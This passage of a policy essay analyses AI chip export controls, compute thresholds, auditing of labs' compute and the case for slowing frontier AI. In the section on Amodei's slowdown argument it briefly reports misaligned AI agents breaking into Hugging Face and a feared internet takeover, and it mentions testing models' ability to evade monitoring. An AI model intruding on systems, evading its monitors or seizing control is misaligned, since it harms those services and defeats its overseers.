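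$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 40{,}000}{80{,}000{,}000{,}000} = 0.5\%$$

to the number of transistors in an H100. However, no working prototype exists. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment, so a project that started now would finish between 2032 and 2034. By then chipmaking may no longer be concentrated enough for a few governments to insist on the meters.

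### Chips that outsiders can't count

The US government could require Nvidia to put meters in its chips, but it can't require the same of Huawei. A treaty that limits large training runs has to account for every cluster big enough to carry one out, so inspectors would have to track Huawei's chips even though the company will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If an H100 does about $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second during training, a run of $10^{26}$ operations takes 90 days on about 32,000 H100s. Huawei's output for 2026 is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, enough for 27 such runs at once, although its customers will need many of those chips for other work and its software is still immature.

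Smuggled chips are also hard to count. Even Nvidia had trouble finding about 50,000 of the chips it had sold to Megaspeed, and inspectors would know less than Nvidia. Anyone who diverted chips into China has good reason not to declare them.

The tightest control on chips may not be the best one for verification, because Chinese companies' computing is easier to oversee when they rent chips abroad than when they train in China. When a Chinese company rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia, the data center's owner knows how many it uses, and Washington can demand records in return for future supplies. The November 2026 rule on remote access strengthens that demand, but if Chinese developers respond by moving their training to China, as SemiAnalysis expects, Washington will learn less about it. The Asia Society similarly argues that allowing some chip sales under a sliding scale would preserve American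 visibility.

Open release also weakens a slowdown, because a limit on new training doesn't affect weights that people have already downloaded. Modifying a finished model takes far less computing power than training one.

### Models that fall below the threshold

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations, as the AI Diffusion Rule did, and the European Union's AI Act uses $10^{25}$. These thresholds stay the same while developers learn to get more capability from the same amount of compute.

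Ho and coauthors estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, the computing power needed to match a model that took $10^{26}$ operations falls to

$$C(t) = \frac{10^{26}}{6^{t}}$$

after $t$ years. The table also gives the hardware for a 90-day run, using the same H100 speed as before and 1.5 kilowatts per chip.

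| Years later | Operations needed | H100s for a 90-day run | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 48 megawatts |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,400 | 8 megawatts |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 900 | 1.3 megawatts |

After two years the run is far below every one of these thresholds, and its power use would hardly stand out among ordinary data centers. It could also finish in three and a half months on 760 H100s, the most that the November rule lets a foreign data center supply to Chinese customers without a license.

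Sixfold a year may be too fast. The earlier estimate, that computing needs halve every eight months, implies an eightfold reduction over two years instead of a 36-fold one. Both estimates are averages, and a developer gets the full benefit only if it knows the latest methods.

Anthropic's models suggest that the problem already exists. OpenAI published figures on how well its models predict text after the first stage of training, and Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with similar figures for Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, including some that set new records. A Chinese account of Kaplan's post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026),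 adds that Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that number in a single training run.

Export controls can't be the main reason that compute thresholds are failing. Anthropic is free to buy any Nvidia chip it can afford, and its models would have fallen below the threshold whether or not the US restricted chip sales to China. Methods published by Chinese developers may have made the thresholds fail a little sooner.

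Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that relying on the $10^{26}$ FLOPs threshold had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of $10^{25}$ for large developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that this is about 100 times below what leading models use and could burden small companies. His figure is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's disclosure that most of its Claude models in 2026 were trained with less than $10^{26}$ FLOPs, though other companies may use much more computing power. Limiting the rule to large developers would answer part of his objection. A tenfold cut in the threshold would offset only about 15 months of efficiency gains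 at the sixfold annual rate.

The disclosure also worries people who want an international agreement. One proposal, known as Plan A, would make new algorithms public on the assumption that governments could monitor every cluster big enough to use them dangerously. backslashN (2026) suggests in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that small, unmonitored clusters may soon be dangerous, if they aren't already. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on which abilities are dangerous. "Most" Claude models need not include the strongest ones. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took about $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations and that newer methods could cut this to $10^{26}$, which would still need a large cluster. These figures are an outsider's guesses, but efficiency gains do reduce the computation needed for a given ability every year, so a threshold can delay the spread of that ability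 without preventing it.

Research still depends heavily on computing power. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource, because developers use huge amounts for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results. CNAS (2025) similarly argued after DeepSeek's success that the country with the most computing power can also run the most experiments on efficiency. Inspectors could therefore learn more from a company's total computing power than from the size of its largest training run.

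### Auditing companies

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose measuring a slowdown by how companies use their chips. Each company would log all its chip-hours, sort them by purpose and publish the totals. In their example, a company that isn't slowing down uses 66 percent of its computing power to make models more capable, while one that is slowing down uses 20 percent for this and 51 percent to serve customers. They concede that companies could cheat a basic version of the system, but think extra checks could keep the error to about 6 percent. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes reporting how companies allocate their computing power.

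A more efficient algorithm can't take a project outside this kind of audit, since the audit covers small runs too. But the audit works only if the company lists all its chips, because a developer with an undeclared warehouse of smuggled H100s could still publish perfect totals. If the 6 percent error means 6 percent of all computing power, a company with a million H100s could also use 60,000 of them for something else, nearly twice as many as the 90-day run needs. The method is therefore better suited to checking a general slowdown than to ruling out one secret project.

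Limits on AI development can cause the same kind of substitution as export controls. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed shared limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Kaplan objects that developers would respond by doing more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. Such a limit could also block a less capable model while allowing a more capable one. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a better pretraining loss than its o3 model, but o3 scores 149 on Anthropic's index of general ability and GPT-4.5 scores 137.

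Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including tests of finished models and of their ability to evade monitoring, and have independent evaluators work inside companies. American developers have begun to accept such evaluators. Getting them into Chinese companies would be much harder, because a government that can refuse to sell chips to a foreign company still can't make it admit evaluators. As models need less computing power, verification depends more on whether the United States and China trust each other enough to grant this access.

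### The argument that a lead buys time

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), makes the best-known recent case for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, though he also wants the United States to stay ahead. He writes that AI progress has accelerated sharply since the summer because AI now helps to build AI. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as those that broke into Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities would greatly reduce the danger, because researchers can now study misbehavior in models capable of it. In his view, a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them.

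Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen in order. AI companies would let in outside evaluators, companies in democracies would coordinate on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and democratic governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He doesn't propose halting training, and he says that coordination could gain time without giving up the American lead.

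A lead matters to this plan because a country two years ahead can slow down for a year and still be first when the most dangerous models arrive, while a country only six months ahead would fall behind. On this argument, export controls support safety by making the lead longer. In a separate paper on the state of competition in 2028, Anthropic argues that tighter chip controls and action against distillation could give democracies a commanding lead, and that the chance to secure it may not last. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that the company repeated its call for tighter controls in July 2026. Such controls would also hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so the company has a commercial interest in supporting them.

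How much time could the controls buy? If a follower has $1/R$ of the leader's computing power, and both use the same methods, the follower can match the leader's current models once algorithms have become $R$ times as efficient. At six times a year, this takes

$$t = \frac{\ln R}{\ln 6} \text{ years}.$$

In Rhodium's scenarios for 2027, the United States has 7 times as much computing power as China under the looser policy and 12 times as much under strict enforcement. Those ratios translate roughly into leads of 13 and 17 months, so strict enforcement adds about four months. Growth in China's chip supply would shorten the lead, while a US advantage in research would lengthen it. If efficiency improved more slowly, each ratio would translate into a longer lead. But four months is well short of the year or two that Amodei hopes for, so most of that lead would have to come from something other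 than stricter enforcement.

Distillation could make the American lead more secure than it looks. If Chinese models depend heavily on the outputs of American ones, slower American releases would slow Chinese developers too. *America First* suggests that coordination among American companies might then work nearly as well as a global agreement, and much sooner. The essay calls this speculation and proposes measuring how much each foreign release depends on American models. Anthropic's campaign against distillation would also weaken the argument if it succeeded, because Chinese progress would then depend less on American releases.

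A lead also provides extra time only if the leader is willing to use it up. In 2022 Jake Sullivan described the US goal as keeping as large a lead as possible, and a government with that goal has no obvious point at which it would slow down. When Amodei published his essay, *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) used the race with China to argue against it. But some leading companies have shown interest in slowing down. The heads of OpenAI and xAI joined Amodei's call, and in November Anthropic announced that it would delay the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, according to 机器之心. That is a real sacrifice for a company in a competitive market, though still far short of a year's delay.

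### The argument that denial feeds the race

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei neglects how Beijing would react to an overwhelming American advantage. If Chinese leaders believe that the first country to build very powerful AI will dominate the other, an attempt to keep them behind gives them a reason to hurry and to take more risks, since the country that is behind has less time for safety.

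Denying China chips could also make it less willing to accept inspection. A chip that needs an American license to keep running is useful for verifying a treaty, but Beijing would also see it as a chip that Washington can switch off. Washington has already cut off ZTE, and it banned sales of the H20 chip to China before allowing them again. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that inspectors would use a list of data centers to find the next targets for sanctions.

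*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal to slow AI if the deal would keep it in second place permanently. The paper still recommends that the United States threaten to throttle trade to bring China into a mutual deal. Restrictions used this way give the target something to gain by agreeing, whereas a permanent ban gives it little reason to negotiate. The difficulty is that China would have to believe that Washington would ease the restrictions after a deal and not reimpose them a year later.

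It is hard to tell how much of China's urgency comes from the controls. Its national AI plan dates from 2017 and its plan for domestic chips from 2015, so it would be competing even without the controls. American companies also race each other, with no export controls between them.

Broad chip controls evidently didn't rule out every agreement on AI safety. In November 2024, two years after the controls took effect, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, as China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) recounts. But the agreement didn't require either side to give up much or admit inspectors, and within weeks both governments had tightened their export controls.

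In July 2026, Xi called for AI to stay secure and controllable, which suggests that Chinese leaders share at least some of the concern about losing control of AI. His statement is weak evidence that they are willing to slow AI development, partly because "controllable" can also refer to political control over models' output.

The two governments also planned a dialogue on AI for September 2026, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wrote beforehand that nobody should expect a treaty, but urged both sides to discuss loss of control and ways to moderate the speed of development. Beijing agreed to plan these talks after four years of chip controls, which counts against the strongest version of the distrust argument. Bessent's department also helped write the November rule on remote access, so Washington didn't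 treat talks as a substitute for controls.

These contacts don't show whether the controls make verification unacceptable to China. A better test would be an American offer to relax particular chip controls in return for inspections of Chinese data centers. Neither government seems to have publicly proposed such an exchange.

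## How can governments predict adaptation before they impose a control?

Governments can often predict the kinds of adaptation a control will cause, but they are much worse at predicting how fast targets will adapt and how well the adaptation will work. The United States has had methods for predicting adaptation since the 1970s but has used them irregularly, and the part of BIS that writes the rules has hardly grown since 2013.

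### The target's calculation

Suppose a country imports an important component. Losing the supply would cost it $10 billion a year for ten years. It could build a substitute for $30 billion, which would then cost an extra $1 billion a year to run. These figures are invented, and the calculation ignores discounting (the lower value of money that comes later). If $p$ is the chance of a ten-year cutoff, building pays when

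$$p \times (10 \times 10) > 30 + (10 \times 1), \quad \text{or } p > 40\%.$$

At first the country puts the chance of a cutoff at 20 percent, so its expected loss is $20 billion and a $40 billion substitute isn't worth building. Then the supplier restricts a related component, or threatens to. If the country now puts the chance at 50 percent, its expected loss rises to $50 billion and it starts building the substitute, so the supplier loses the customer without having cut off the component. Yangtze Memory's campaign to remove American technology fits this pattern, since it began after the company saw what happened to ZTE.

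A later promise of supply may not reverse the decision. Once the country has spent the $30 billion, it compares only the $10 billion in running costs with the risk of losing $100 billion. It will keep the plant going unless it thinks the chance of a cutoff has fallen below 10 percent, so a promise that only brings its estimate back to the original 20 percent would not be enough.

| Situation | Building or continuing pays above this chance of a cutoff |
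|---|---|
| Basic example | 40% |
| The substitute prevents only 60% of the loss | 67% |
| The government pays $20 billion of a company's costs | 20% |
| The country has already spent half the $30 billion | 25% |
| The plant is finished | 10% |

The example also assumes that the country must decide now. If it could wait for a cutoff and then build the plant in four years, a cutoff would cost it $76 billion: $40 billion in losses while it builds, $30 billion for the plant and $6 billion to run it. Building early would then pay off only if the chance of a cutoff were above 53 percent. A country has more reason to start before a cutoff when the technology takes longer to copy.

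To predict substitution, a government therefore has to estimate what the target believes about future supply, which may differ from what the government intends. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* says the United States historically adjusted controls because an adversary's behavior, the technology or the threat had changed, and never used them as leverage in negotiations. Washington can trade away a control in one deal and reimpose it in the next dispute, so a buyer has little reason to put the risk below 10 percent.

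### Checking for other suppliers

The oldest method is a foreign-availability review. In 1977 Congress told the president not to control products that the Soviet bloc could freely buy elsewhere, unless national security required it, and the Export Administration Act of 1979 kept the rule. GAO's *Commerce's Assessment of the Foreign Availability of Controlled Items Can Be More Effective* (1988) lists four conditions a foreign product must meet to count as available: it must be about as good as the American one, the target must be able to get it, it must fall outside US export controls, and there must be enough of it for the target's military needs.

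A company or trade association can ask the Commerce Department to review whether a controlled product is available from foreign suppliers. Commerce staff then collect brochures and intelligence reports, talk to manufacturers and sometimes visit factories. If they find that it is available, the president can still keep the control and try to persuade the supplying countries to stop selling. If those talks have not succeeded after 18 months, Commerce can no longer require a license.

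Commerce's early record on foreign availability assessments was poor. By July 1987 it had started 35 and finished nine. Two of the nine ended controls, one on saws for cutting silicon wafers and the other on a type of infrared detector. In three cases Commerce decided that the existing rules didn't require a license, and in four it found no foreign availability. The nine took 16 months on average, against a standard of 90 days, and one unfinished case had been open for almost four years.

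GAO's *Implementation of the Foreign Availability Provisions of the Export Administration Act* (1987) told Congress that its 1985 amendments had not reduced the number of controlled products, although legislators had intended them to. GAO blamed this on the difficulty of getting information from foreign companies and on Commerce's reluctance to overrule the Defense Department. Defense often disputed findings that would end a control but had never disputed one that would keep a control in place.

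A later case went better. In July 2014 SEMI, the trade association for chipmaking suppliers, told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that China could already make plasma etching machines, which carve circuits into silicon. BIS officials visited a Chinese manufacturer of the machines and a Chinese foundry that used one. Seven months after SEMI's request, BIS concluded in a Federal Register notice (2015) that the Chinese machines were comparable to American ones and plentiful enough to make the control ineffective. In May 2015, BIS made American machines of this type eligible for a license exception for civilian buyers.

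That review shows that officials can learn a lot by looking at a factory. But it came after China had built the machines, and American companies had asked for it because they were losing sales. A foreign-availability review can show that someone has already spent the $30 billion in the example, but not whether the target is about to spend it. Before imposing a new control, officials would also have to find out how far the target's domestic projects had progressed, who was paying for them, and what they still had to import.

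As the National Research Council pointed out in 1996, officials had to consider foreign availability for goods on the Commerce list, but the State Department could ignore it for goods on the Munitions List. Unlike Commerce, State also didn't have to review its list periodically. Strong encryption was then on the Munitions List, and commercial satellites returned to it in 1999, so the law didn't require the check that might have warned officials about foreign suppliers of either.

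### Playing the other side

In a wargame, one team plays the controlling government and another plays the target, so officials can see responses they might not have thought of. CSIS's *Beyond the Brink* (2019) describes two one-day games about economic conflict between the United States and China. Former American officials and other experts played both sides, while a control group invented news and market reactions.

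The China team feared Entity List designations more than tariffs. It refused to bargain over industrial subsidies, courted other countries, and put up with American pressure while it worked toward self-reliance. China did much the same over the next few years. The games also suggested that once a conflict escalated far enough, the two economies would partly separate even if neither side wanted that, and that companies would remember the conflict after a deal.

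The games were less accurate about retaliation. In the second game, the China team considered cutting off rare-earth exports to Japan but decided against it as too harsh. CSIS also concluded that China preferred informal pressure, such as stricter inspections. China later imposed formal export controls on gallium and germanium and announced others on rare earths. The games took place before the broad chip controls, so the players were reacting to milder American measures. CSIS warned that no Chinese officials or experts had taken part and that each game lasted only six or seven hours.

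An MIT game came closer on this point. Lawfare's *America Needs a Single Integrated Operational Plan for Economic Conflict With China* describes how the China team retaliated by restricting industrial inputs, including chemicals for making medicines. But the article appeared in December 2023, four months after China began requiring export licenses for gallium and germanium, so the players may already have had a real example to follow.

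CNAS's *No Winners in This Game* (2023) drew a different lesson from its own game. Limited sanctions seemed unlikely to change Chinese policy, but the United States and its partners hesitated to impose severe ones because they feared damaging their own economies. CNAS also concluded that denying technology takes a long time to work and would help little shortly before a war.

A game that people play once or twice can add to the list of responses that officials should prepare for, but it can't give the probability of each one. Dallas (2024) suggests several responses that are easy to overlook, including completely redesigning a product and finding other technical ways to reach the same goal.

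For a rule with technical limits, a red team, which tries to defeat a plan before an opponent does, may be more useful than a wargame. Officials could give a few chip engineers the draft rule and ask them to design the best product it would still allow. Engineers given the 2022 rule would probably have thought of slowing the link between chips, as Nvidia did with the A800. A lawyer on the team could have pointed out that BIS's advice allowed Chinese companies to rent chips. The Stimson Center's *Hybrid AI and Human Red Teams* proposes that people and AI systems test every US technology policy this way before the government issues it. There seems to be no public record of such a test on the chip rules.

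GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* reports that BIS consulted experts in other agencies and companies on the 2022 rule, as well as an advisory committee with members from industry. But BIS put the rule into force before the public could comment, partly to prevent stockpiling. Wide consultation finds more loopholes but also warns the target, which is a good reason to use a small red team that can keep the plans secret.

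### Writing the forecast down

Officials can learn from a prediction only if they record it before they know the result. A useful forecast names a response, a date, a probability and an indicator that would show whether the response had happened. A common way to score it is

$$(f - o)^2,$$

where $f$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An official who gives a 70 percent chance to something that happens scores 0.09, and one who gives it 20 percent scores 0.64. Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. Over many forecasts, the average shows whether an agency's predictions are better than guessing.

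US law has required something similar, but without numbers. When the Commerce Department imposed or extended a control for foreign-policy reasons, it had to tell Congress how likely the control was to achieve its purpose, whether foreign supplies existed and how other countries would react. GAO found in 1989 that five of these reports generally covered the required subjects. But covering a subject is much easier than being right about it, and without probabilities or dates the reports were hard to score later.

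Rhodium Group's forecasts of the computing gap are a better example. They give a number for 2027 under each policy, so anyone who can estimate both countries' computing power can later check them. BIS could make similar forecasts for its November 2026 rule on remote access. The table lists some indicators it might use.

| Possible response | What to measure | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion through new countries | Number and average price of servers that China imports from each country | Customs records |
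| Training moves to China | Share of major Chinese models trained on chips inside China | Developers' technical reports |
| Rentals kept just under the limit | Data centers whose Chinese customers use slightly less than the limit | Cloud companies' records |
| Faster substitution | Chinese output of high-bandwidth memory and working AI chips | Company accounts and dismantled products |
| Allied firms fill the gap | Share of toolmakers' sales that goes to China | Company accounts |

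Some of this information is hard to get. The first indicator requires data on controlled goods leaving third countries, and Matt Borman, a former senior BIS official, said the bureau needs better information about them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Former Official* (2025). A target may also change its behavior once it knows what officials are watching. A smuggler can mislabel servers or send them through another port, so BIS would need several indicators and might have to keep some of them secret.

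### Expiry dates

A control with an expiry date ends unless the government evaluates it and decides to renew it, so officials have to compare their predictions with the results. An expiry date can also weaken the target's reason to adapt. In the example, a cutoff that was certain to happen and lasted three years would cost the country $30 billion, while building a substitute and running it for those three years would cost $33 billion. The country would do better to wait, as long as it believed the control would end.

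American experience suggests that an expiry date and evidence of foreign availability may not make a control easy to remove. Under the *Export Administration Act of 1979*, foreign-policy controls expired after a year unless the president extended them. In January 1989 the Commerce Department candidly described the foreign availability of almost all the items under these controls, according to follow-up notes to a review by GAO (1987). Yet in 1990 GAO still considered foreign-policy controls easier to impose and harder to remove than national-security ones.

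Even an honest evaluation may not end a control if the control has a purpose other than denying the item to its target. GAO's 1987 review noted that some foreign-policy controls were symbolic and largely unenforceable. A government that wants to show disapproval of another country may not care whether that country can buy the item elsewhere.

The Act also had an expiry date, but when it lapsed in 1994, the president kept the controls in place by executive order. An expiry date therefore needs a rule about who can renew the control and on what evidence. Under such a rule, a divided Congress could let a useful control end by accident, and the target would know when that might happen. Requiring an evaluation by a fixed date, without ending the control automatically, would avoid that risk but put less pressure on officials.

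### Asking allies

Coordinating with allies helps prevent adaptation, because a target can't switch to suppliers in countries that have joined the control. It also helps governments predict adaptation, because the Dutch government knows more than BIS about what a Dutch toolmaker can sell, and Malaysian customs officers can see shipments that American officers can't.

The formal channel is the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 members agree on lists of military and dual-use goods to control. It decides by consensus and its members include Russia, so it is poorly suited to planning controls on China. The United States has therefore also worked with smaller groups. In April 2024 it set up a network with Japan and South Korea to share information on illicit technology transfers. That year BIS also created a license exception for some chipmaking equipment going to countries with equivalent controls,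 which gives allies a commercial reason to adopt them. GAO describes both steps but doesn't report how much diversion or substitution they prevented.

Games suggest that allies watch closely how committed Washington is. In a CNAS wargame described in Export Compliance Daily's *Allies Viewed as Less Willing to Derisk From China* (2025), other countries "froze" their efforts to depend less on China once the US team prioritized a trade deal. Emily Kilcrease, who directs the CNAS program behind the game, said it was an open question how far this would happen in reality. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that Washington's policy changes already make it hard for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan to plan. An ally that expects the United States to relax a control next year has little reason to give up its own sales now.

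*Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) uses CoCom's history to question whether controls on China will be as powerful as their supporters claim. CoCom's members agreed that the Soviet bloc was a military threat and traded relatively little with it, whereas many US allies depend on China as a customer. A forecast should therefore treat allied cooperation as uncertain and estimate what the target could still buy if one important supplier did not join the controls.

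### Can BIS do this work?

GAO's audits suggest that BIS would struggle to use these methods regularly. In 2007 GAO told Congress that neither State nor Commerce had assessed how effective its export controls were. Senators later asked GAO to study the effectiveness of the 2022 chip rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Senators Request GAO Report on Effectiveness of Export Controls on Semiconductors*. GAO's December 2024 report covers how BIS developed and carried out the chip rules and how companies complied. Its stated scope doesn't include whether the rules slowed China or how China adapted.

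GAO's *Commerce Should Improve Workforce Planning and Information Sharing* (2025) found that BIS's funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024. Most of the new posts were for work other than writing rules and reviewing licenses.

| Part of BIS | Funded posts, 2013 | Funded posts, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Export Administration, which writes rules and reviews licenses | 217 | 218 |
| Export Enforcement | 171 | 247 |
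| Whole bureau | 403 | 585 |

Of the 182 additional posts, 104 went to a new office that protects American communications technology from foreign threats. Meanwhile, Export Administration took on the response to Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, the chip rules and some firearms exports. BIS last made a long-term staffing plan in 2016, and officials couldn't tell GAO what had become of it because the employees involved had left. BIS may similarly lose track of what it predicted about a control five years earlier.

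BIS also keeps information about license applications in several classified and unclassified systems, and the Defense, Energy and State departments can't easily see all of it. GAO described a similar problem in 1988, when Commerce and Defense each complained that the other was withholding evidence about foreign suppliers. Commerce agreed with all four of GAO's 2025 recommendations.

Some recent problems have less to do with staff numbers. CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* reports allegations by former officials that Commerce failed to act on evidence of chip smuggling. In December 2026 a source told CBS News that such cases "died inside Commerce", and the network reported that investigators had turned to the FBI. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democrat, blamed BIS's problems on political leaders who distrusted its career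 experts. If these accusations from critics and former employees are accurate, BIS had good evidence of circumvention and didn't use it, and better forecasting would not have helped.

Powers (2026) reports in *Mind the Gap* that Commerce is now concentrating on enforcement and talking less to industry. Companies are often the first to notice a new foreign competitor, as in the etching case, so BIS may learn about substitution later than it used to. But companies also want to sell, so an evaluator that relied on them would hear too much about foreign competitors and too little about smuggling. An independent evaluator with access to license records and intelligence would help with both problems. GAO already has some of this access, but it normally studies a control after it has been imposed.

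### Three designs for chip controls

A government choosing among full denial, sales of older chips and supervised rental can compare the adaptations that each one invites.

| Design | Likely ways around it | Target's reason to build its own chips | What the US can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full denial | Stockpiling beforehand and smuggling afterward | Strongest | Very little |
| Sale of older chips | Chips designed to fit just under the limit, and larger orders to make up for lower speed | Weaker if buyers trust the supply | How many chips it sells |
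| Supervised rental | Shell companies and orders split to stay under a limit | Weaker if customers trust the access | Who rents, how many chips and for how long |

Full denial makes the loss certain. In the example, it would cost the target $100 billion, so the target would build a substitute even if it prevented only half the loss. The strongest objection to full denial is therefore that it helps Chinese chipmakers by giving them every customer in the country. It is the best of the three designs if China can't build good substitutes for many years, and the worst if it can build them sooner. It also depends more than the other two on catching smugglers.

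Selling older chips is supposed to keep the target dependent. Suppose that in the example they prevent 70 percent of the loss. The target still loses $3 billion a year, or $30 billion over the decade, which is less than the $40 billion cost of a substitute. But if $q$ is the chance that the supplier later stops selling the older chips too, the target builds when

$$30 + 70q > 40, \quad \text{or } q > 14\%.$$

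When the United States allowed some H200 sales to China in January 2026, it arranged to collect a share of the revenue through a 25 percent tariff on the chips as they passed through the US, according to CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026). The strongest objection to such sales is that China gets the computing power immediately, while Beijing decides whether its companies become dependent on American chips. Beijing can let them buy enough American chips to train their next models and still require them to use Chinese chips for everything else.

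Under supervised rental, Chinese companies use American chips in data centers that US cloud companies run. The provider keeps the chips, sees how much computing each customer does and can end access within minutes. This arrangement would give officials the best data for testing their forecasts. But the risk of being cut off also gives customers a reason to keep investing in domestic chips, as predicted in the example.

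The strongest objection is that a provider that takes back its chips can't take back what the customer made with them. A Chinese developer could train a model on rented chips, download the weights and publish them the same day. Supervision would have to cover what customers train as well as how many chips they use, and Chinese companies may refuse to let American ones look that closely. Chatham House recommends combining controls on chips with compute thresholds, checks on cloud customers and limits on access to finished models, because a target would find it harder to get around all of them at once. This combination might catch a training run before it finished, but BIS would also have to predict how targets would respond to each added measure.

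Rhodium Group concludes that neither supervised rental nor strict denial makes sense unless the United States first stops smuggling and unregulated rental, since a Chinese company that can get chips secretly has no need to accept supervision.
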